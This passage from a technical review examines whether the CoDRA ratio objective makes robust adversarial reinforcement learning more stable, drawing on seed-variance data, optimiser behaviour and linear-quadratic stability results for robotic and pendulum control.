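Estimating the force doesn't guarantee accurate walking. In *ReACT*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that the ADAPT robot still drifted sideways under larger one-handed loads. Their humanoid estimates the force with a learned network instead of a physical model. During training, three copies of the robot start from the same state and follow the same command, one with no load, one with 4 kilograms in the left hand and one with 4 kilograms in the right. The policy loses reward when their movements differ, so the objective directly penalizes the load's effect on the motion without dividing by the load's size. The real robot reached its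 goal without a collision in all 40 navigation trials with a weight in one hand. The simulated tests used loads within the training range, so they don't show how the method copes with heavier ones.

A curriculum can also work without an observer. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) trains a policy to adjust the footholds, timing and forces of a conventional controller for a four-legged robot. During training, sudden shoves change the robot's speed by up to 1 metre per second at first, then 2 and finally 3. In tests with shoves of up to 5 metres per second in six directions, the robot stayed up in 77% of episodes, compared with 50% for a conventional controller and 54% for a standard learned policy. All three completed every undisturbed episode. Training and testing were both in simulation, and the standard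 policy had not trained for this test, so the difference doesn't show which design is better in principle.

Banuş and colleagues trained each policy on 85 million steps of experience, 850 times as many as Lee and Lee used for their robot arms. In their method, a designer still decides how strong the shoves should be and when to strengthen them, whereas CoDRA is meant to determine such settings through the ratio. Nobody has yet tested whether the ratio can be used to set them well on a walking robot.

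## Does a ratio objective make policy updates smoother or more stable?

In March 2026, Lee and Lee credited their method's results on Pusher, the harder arm task, to the objective's fractional form, which "enables smoother trade-offs and results in more stable policy updates". The revised paper drops this sentence but still describes steadier training as a purpose of the method, on the grounds that dividing by batch averages should prevent exploding gradients and keep the two players balanced while the critics' estimates fluctuate.

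"Smoother" and "more stable" could refer to several properties, each with its own test:

- **A smooth objective.** The gradient changes gradually as the policy changes, without kinks. To test this, compare gradients at neighbouring policies.
- **Small updates.** The controller's behaviour changes little from one update to the next. To test this, record how far its actions move at a fixed set of states after each update.
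- **Convergence.** Both policies settle. To test this, freeze one policy, retrain the other and see how much it still gains.
- **Stability while learning.** Every controller along the way keeps the system from diverging. In a linear system this is a direct calculation, and for a pendulum one can count the falls during training.

An algorithm can have one of these properties without the others. In a linear example below, arbitrarily small updates still make the system unstable.

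### The spread between training runs

Neither version of the paper reports gradient sizes or the change in the policy per update. The nearest evidence is the spread of final costs across random seeds, which is a rough proxy because training that fluctuates a lot can still reach the same final cost every time. The table compares CoDRA with the baseline that had the lowest average cost in each test, over twenty seeds per method.

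| Test | CoDRA, standard deviation | Baseline, standard deviation | CoDRA, relative to its mean | Baseline, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, no force | 0.09 | 0.90 (random forces) | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Double pendulum, force of 2 | 0.11 | 1.45 (random forces) | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Double pendulum, force of 4 | 0.74 | 1.47 (RARL) | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Double pendulum, force of 6 | 1.20 | 0.91 (RARL) | 0.16 | 0.11 |
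| Single pendulum, no force | 3.92 | 0.44 (RARL) | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Single pendulum, force of 6 | 22.84 | 19.02 (RARL) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

CoDRA's runs varied much less on the undisturbed double pendulum but much more on the undisturbed single pendulum. With twenty seeds, chance alone can make one standard deviation about 1.6 times as large as another, and the ratio can be higher when a few bad runs dominate, as they probably do here. The differences at a force of 6 are therefore too small to interpret.

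The spread also mostly rises and falls with the average cost. Costs can't be negative, so a method with a low average has less room to vary. Relative to the mean, CoDRA's spread is about the same as the baseline's in three of the six rows, including the row with the tenfold difference. Only the double pendulum result at a force of 2 suggests that CoDRA trained more consistently than its lower cost would imply.

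Lee and Lee saved five copies of each policy, one every 20,000 steps, but evaluated only the last. Evaluating the other four would require no new training and would show whether CoDRA's controllers improve steadily or swing sharply between good and bad performance.

### What the optimiser cancels

CoDRA divides by the batch average cost plus 1, which changes only the length of the controller's gradient. Lee and Lee use the Adam optimiser for every method, and Adam undoes most such changes. It divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If every gradient is half as large, both quantities halve and the step stays the same.

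The cancellation takes time because, with Adam's usual settings, the average of the gradients covers about ten updates and the average of their squares covers about a thousand. Suppose the average cost rises from 4 to 9, so CoDRA divides by 10 instead of 5. If the rise is sudden, the controller's steps are 48% shorter after 100 updates, 31% shorter after 1,000 and 7% shorter after 3,000. If the rise is spread over 20,000 updates, the controller's steps are never more than about 5% shorter. Training lasts 100,000 steps, so only sudden changes matter.

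The division could help when the cost estimates change suddenly. Suppose the estimates double from 4 to 8 within a few updates, and their gradients double too. In RARL, Adam's steps would be about 76% longer after 100 updates. In CoDRA, they would be about 10% longer, because the gradient grows only from 1/5 to 2/9 of the original undivided gradient. However, the replay buffer can hold a million transitions, ten times as many as training produces, so it never discards any and its contents change slowly. Such a jump could therefore come only from the critics.

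They are most likely to do so early on, when an untrained critic can return negative estimates. The revised update divides by the absolute value of the batch average plus 1. Without the absolute value, an average of −0.9 would make the update ten times longer, and an average of −2 would reverse it. CoDRA needs this safeguard only because it divides the update, which plain DDPG doesn't do.

The adversary's update is different because it weighs cost against disturbance energy. Adam rescales the whole update but does not change this balance. If the ratio makes training more stable, it should therefore do so mainly by changing which disturbances the adversary chooses. This is an inference from the formulas and optimiser settings, and Lee and Lee have not tested it.

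### How taking turns can destabilise a system

Linear systems allow a more exact study of what happens when a controller and an adversary learn together. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar applied RARL's alternating scheme to linear systems with quadratic costs. The scheme failed easily even with exact gradients, which rules out noise and neural networks as causes.

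Their example has one state variable:

x(t+1) = 2.7x(t) − 0.45u(t) − 0.15w(t)

Without control, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step. The controller plays u = kx and the adversary w = −ℓx. (Zhang and colleagues write the controller's gain with the opposite sign.) At each step the state is multiplied by

2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15ℓ

and the system is stable if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1. The controller lowers, and the adversary raises, the total of x² + u² − 2.07w². This is the penalised game of H-infinity control with a penalty weight of 2.07, and its equilibrium is at k = 5.50 and ℓ = 0.88.

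Suppose training starts at k = 4.6 with no adversary. The multiplier is 0.63, so the system is stable. From x = 1, the adversary's score is then

(22.16 − 2.07ℓ²) / (1 − (0.63 + 0.15ℓ)²)

The score is 37 at ℓ = 0, 51 at ℓ = 1 and 103 at ℓ = 2, and it grows without limit as ℓ approaches 2.47, where the multiplier reaches 1. An adversary that follows its gradient therefore drives the system to instability. The penalty is too small to prevent this because the controller's squared gain, 3.64, exceeds the penalty weight.

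The squared gain is below 2.07 only for k between 4.95 and 6.66. Zhang and colleagues call controllers in this range robustly stabilising. The range that is stable without an adversary is much wider, from 3.78 to 8.22, so a controller can be stable before adversarial training and still be a bad starting point for it.

A robustly stabilising start isn't enough either. At k = 6.6 the squared gain is 1.88, and the adversary's training converges to ℓ = −2.56, which makes the multiplier −0.65. Now the algorithm freezes the adversary and trains the controller. The disturbance is 2.56x, so the penalty term subtracts 13.6x² from the score at every step, and the controller minimises

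(k² − 12.6) / (1 − (2.316 − 0.45k)²)

This falls from 54 at k = 6.6 to 12.5 at k = 5 and 4.6 at k = 4. At k = 3 it is −54, and it falls toward minus infinity as k approaches 2.92, where the system becomes unstable. During the updates, k passes the equilibrium at 5.50 and keeps falling, because the disturbance energy that the controller provokes improves its score. Zhang and colleagues found that even a step size of 10⁻¹⁰ eventually leads to instability, so small updates don't guarantee stability.

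### Would CoDRA's updates avoid these failures?

CoDRA leaves disturbance energy out of the controller's objective, which removes the incentive behind the second failure. Against the same frozen adversary, a controller that minimises cost alone would stop at about k = 4.2, where the system is stable with or without that adversary.

It would still be fragile. At k = 4.2 the squared gain is about 10, far outside the robustly stabilising range, and the adversary moves next. Suppose the system starts at x = 0.1, there is no discounting, and the batch averages equal the true totals. With the offset of 1, CoDRA's adversary raises (J1 + 1)/(J2 + 1), which is about 1.5 when the adversary does nothing and about 10 at the edge of stability. The adversary would therefore push the system to that edge despite the ratio objective, as it would in RARL.

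In practice both methods cap the force, which keeps the state of this linear system bounded as long as the controller is stable by itself. A cap does not protect a double pendulum in this way, because a limited force can still topple it.

### Updating the adversary before every controller step

The second failure comes from updating the controller many times in a row against a frozen adversary. The first small step is in the right direction, but the adversary's response is soon out of date. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a double loop. The inner loop trains the adversary, starting from no disturbance, until it finds the worst response to the current controller. The outer loop then updates the controller once. Both loops use the natural policy gradient, which corrects the ordinary gradient for how strongly the system visits each state.

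They proved that if the first controller is robustly stabilising and the step size is below a limit they give, every later controller is also robustly stabilising, and the controllers converge to the equilibrium. In the example, a faster variant called Gauss-Newton, which also corrects for the curvature of the objective, takes k from 6.6 to 5.78, then 5.52, then 5.50. All four values lie between 4.95 and 6.66.

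When the starting controller is not robustly stabilising, Zhang and colleagues first lower its H-infinity norm directly, estimating the slope from small changes to k in both directions. They used this method to correct the start at k = 4.6, after which even a simple scheme with one step per player converged quickly.

The simulations also covered simultaneous updates, in which both players change at once. These usually converged from robustly stabilising starting points, though nobody had proved that they always would. Some schedules with several adversary steps per controller step failed even from good starting points.

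In Lee and Lee's pendulum experiments, CoDRA updated both players at every time step, while RARL's players took turns in blocks of ten episodes (1,000 time steps on the single pendulum). Any difference in stability between the two methods could therefore come from the schedule instead of the objective. The long blocks did no visible harm on the single pendulum, at least, since RARL had the lowest undisturbed cost and a small spread there.

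### Which updates keep a gain bound?

A designer who already has a robust controller may want to improve its average performance without losing the gain bound during the policy updates. *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) studies this problem for mixed H₂/H∞ control, where the objective is an upper bound on the average cost.

In ordinary average-case control, the cost grows without bound as the controller approaches instability, so any method that lowers the cost in small enough steps keeps the controller stable, whichever descent direction it takes. The cost does not grow this way near a limit on the gain, so an update can cross that limit without a sharp rise in cost. In the scalar example x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) with u = −Kx, requiring the squared gain to stay below 2.5 restricts K to between 0.816 and 1.073. The upper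 bound on the cost has its minimum of 1.88 at K = 0.884 and rises only to 2.04 at K = 0.816 and 2.32 at K = 1.073.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient and Gauss-Newton methods never cross the bound if the step size is below a known limit. They call this implicit regularisation because nothing in the algorithm enforces the bound. The proof uses the solution of the Riccati equation for the current controller, which is a storage function, and shows that a slightly altered version of it certifies that the next controller also meets the bound.

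Gauss-Newton begins at K = 0.82, close to the boundary, and moves to 0.906, 0.885 and 0.884. The squared gain starts at 2.49 and never exceeds 2.28 after that.

They say it is unclear whether the property holds for the plain policy gradient. In the scalar example, the plain gradient contains an extra factor that grows without limit near the boundary. With the objective they analyse in most detail, which is equivalent to risk-sensitive control, this factor is 20 at K = 0.82. With the same step size, a plain gradient update would move K from 0.82 to about 2.5, where the system is unstable. A smaller step size would be safe from K = 0.82 but not from a start close enough to the boundary, so no single step size is safe everywhere. Shrinking the step whenever an update would break the bound avoids this, but the method may then need infinitely many updates to converge.

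CoDRA's controller uses neither of the two safe methods. Adam does shorten steps when gradients are large, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### The worst-case ratio has a kink

In theory, the ratio objective itself is no smoother than an ordinary cost. The fixed-policy ratio J1/J2 is as smooth as J1 and J2, provided that J2 stays away from zero. The worst-case ratio is less smooth than an ordinary cost, as its kink at K = 1 in the scalar example shows.

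Ordinary gradient descent keeps jumping back and forth across the optimum here instead of settling. Starting from K = 0.99 with a step size of 0.05, K moves to 1.09, then 0.67, 1.00 and 0.70. A well-trained adversary could cause a similar problem in practice, because it would switch between constant and alternating pushes each time the controller crossed K = 1.

Despite the kink, Guo and Hu proved that direct search can find the best controller when the controller observes the full state. Their proof relies on two properties of the worst-case ratio. First, the ratio grows without limit towards the edge of stability, whereas the gain bound does not. Second, every stationary point of the ratio is a global minimum. A kink has no single gradient, so they use the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all averages of the gradients found arbitrarily close by. A point is stationary if this set contains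 zero. At K = 1 the set contains every slope from −2 to 6, so K = 1 is stationary and therefore a global minimum.

They analyse Goldstein's search method, which considers all gradients within a small radius of the current controller. It finds their shortest weighted average and moves the controller one radius in the opposite direction. At K = 0.99 with a radius of 0.05, the slopes on the two sides can average to zero, so a stationary point may be close and the radius should shrink. If the radii shrink at a suitable rate, every controller the method produces stabilises the system and the worst-case ratio converges to its minimum.

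The guarantee gives no rate for how fast the ratio itself approaches the minimum. Finding the shortest vector exactly is difficult, so practical versions sample gradients at random nearby controllers. In simulation, a version that only measures the ratio, without a model of the system, closely followed the model-based one when it had enough data. The 2026 work on convex liftings continues this research.

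None of this carries over directly to CoDRA, which never calculates the worst case.

### When every update contains an error

The double loop's guarantees assume exact updates, which no learning algorithm makes. Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, asked whether errors in the updates accumulate. Risk-sensitive control minimises the average of an exponential of the cost, which penalises variation in the cost as well as a high average. For linear systems, it has the same optimal controller as the penalised game, so a double loop can solve it too.

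Cui and colleagues proved that each loop removes at least a fixed share of its remaining error per round. They also showed that the inner loop, which trains the adversary, doesn't need more rounds to reach a given accuracy as the outer loop proceeds. Their main result is that if the error in each update stays below some threshold, the controller ends up close to the optimum, and smaller errors bring it closer.

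The scalar example shows where such a threshold comes from. With a limit of 2.5 on the squared gain, the permitted controllers range from 0.816 to 1.073, and an exact Gauss-Newton step from any of them lands between 0.884 and 0.970. Every step can therefore be off by up to 0.067 in either direction without breaking the bound, but a larger error could break it.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on a linear model of a pole on a cart, adding a random error of fixed size to every update of both players. In 50 runs the controllers still came close to the optimum, and the H-infinity norm stayed below the required level throughout. The algorithm also found a nearly optimal controller when it learned from 10,000 noisy measurements instead of a model. This is a much stronger form of stability than anything Lee and Lee have shown for CoDRA, but it applies only when the pole is near upright, where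 the linear model is accurate, and the algorithm must start from a robust controller.

### Separating the possible causes

If CoDRA does train more steadily on some tasks, there are at least three possible causes. Its adversary may be weaker, dividing by batch averages may help, or the ratio itself may set the penalty on disturbances better than a fixed weight would.

The first explanation has the most support from other work, including Pinto and colleagues' warning about very large forces and the 2025 study in which a gradually strengthened adversary made learning more stable. But a weak adversary can't be the whole explanation on the double pendulum, because plain DDPG has no adversary and its undisturbed cost there was about 30 times CoDRA's.

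The comparison with the random-force baseline is inconclusive because Lee and Lee didn't match the baseline's forces to those of CoDRA's adversary. The baseline's squared force averaged 9 on both tasks. On the single pendulum, the adversary's squared force could not exceed 6.25, so the random forces were stronger on average. On the double pendulum, the limit was 25, and the paper doesn't report how much force the adversary used.

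An experiment could separate the causes by changing one element at a time. Every variant would use the same force limit, and both players would update at every step.

| Variant | Controller's gradient | Adversary's gradient | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | cost | cost | the starting point |
| RARL with division | cost, divided by its batch average plus 1 | the same | the division alone |
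| RARL with matched force | cost | cost, with outputs scaled down to CoDRA's disturbance energy | a weaker adversary alone |
| Fixed penalty | cost | cost minus a constant multiple of disturbance energy | a penalty without the ratio |
| CoDRA | cost, divided as above | both terms, each divided by its own average plus 1 | the full method |

The matched-force variant needs the most care because CoDRA's disturbance energy changes during training. The experimenter would have to record that energy and scale RARL's disturbances to match it throughout. If this variant trained as steadily as CoDRA, the weaker adversary would be enough to explain CoDRA's stability. If a fixed penalty trained as steadily, the ratio would not be the cause. There would be good evidence for the ratio itself only if CoDRA trained more steadily than all the others.

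Repeating the RARL variants with plain gradient descent instead of Adam would test the argument about the optimiser. If the argument is right, the division should make little difference with Adam and a large difference without it.

Each run should record the change in the controller's actions per update, the adversary's force and the number of falls, since the final cost alone doesn't show in which sense a run was "stable". Comparing how much each variant's costs vary between runs would also take more seeds. Even if the costs were normally distributed, reliably detecting a standard deviation 1.5 times as large would take about 50 seeds per variant, and the occasional very bad runs on the single pendulum would raise that number.
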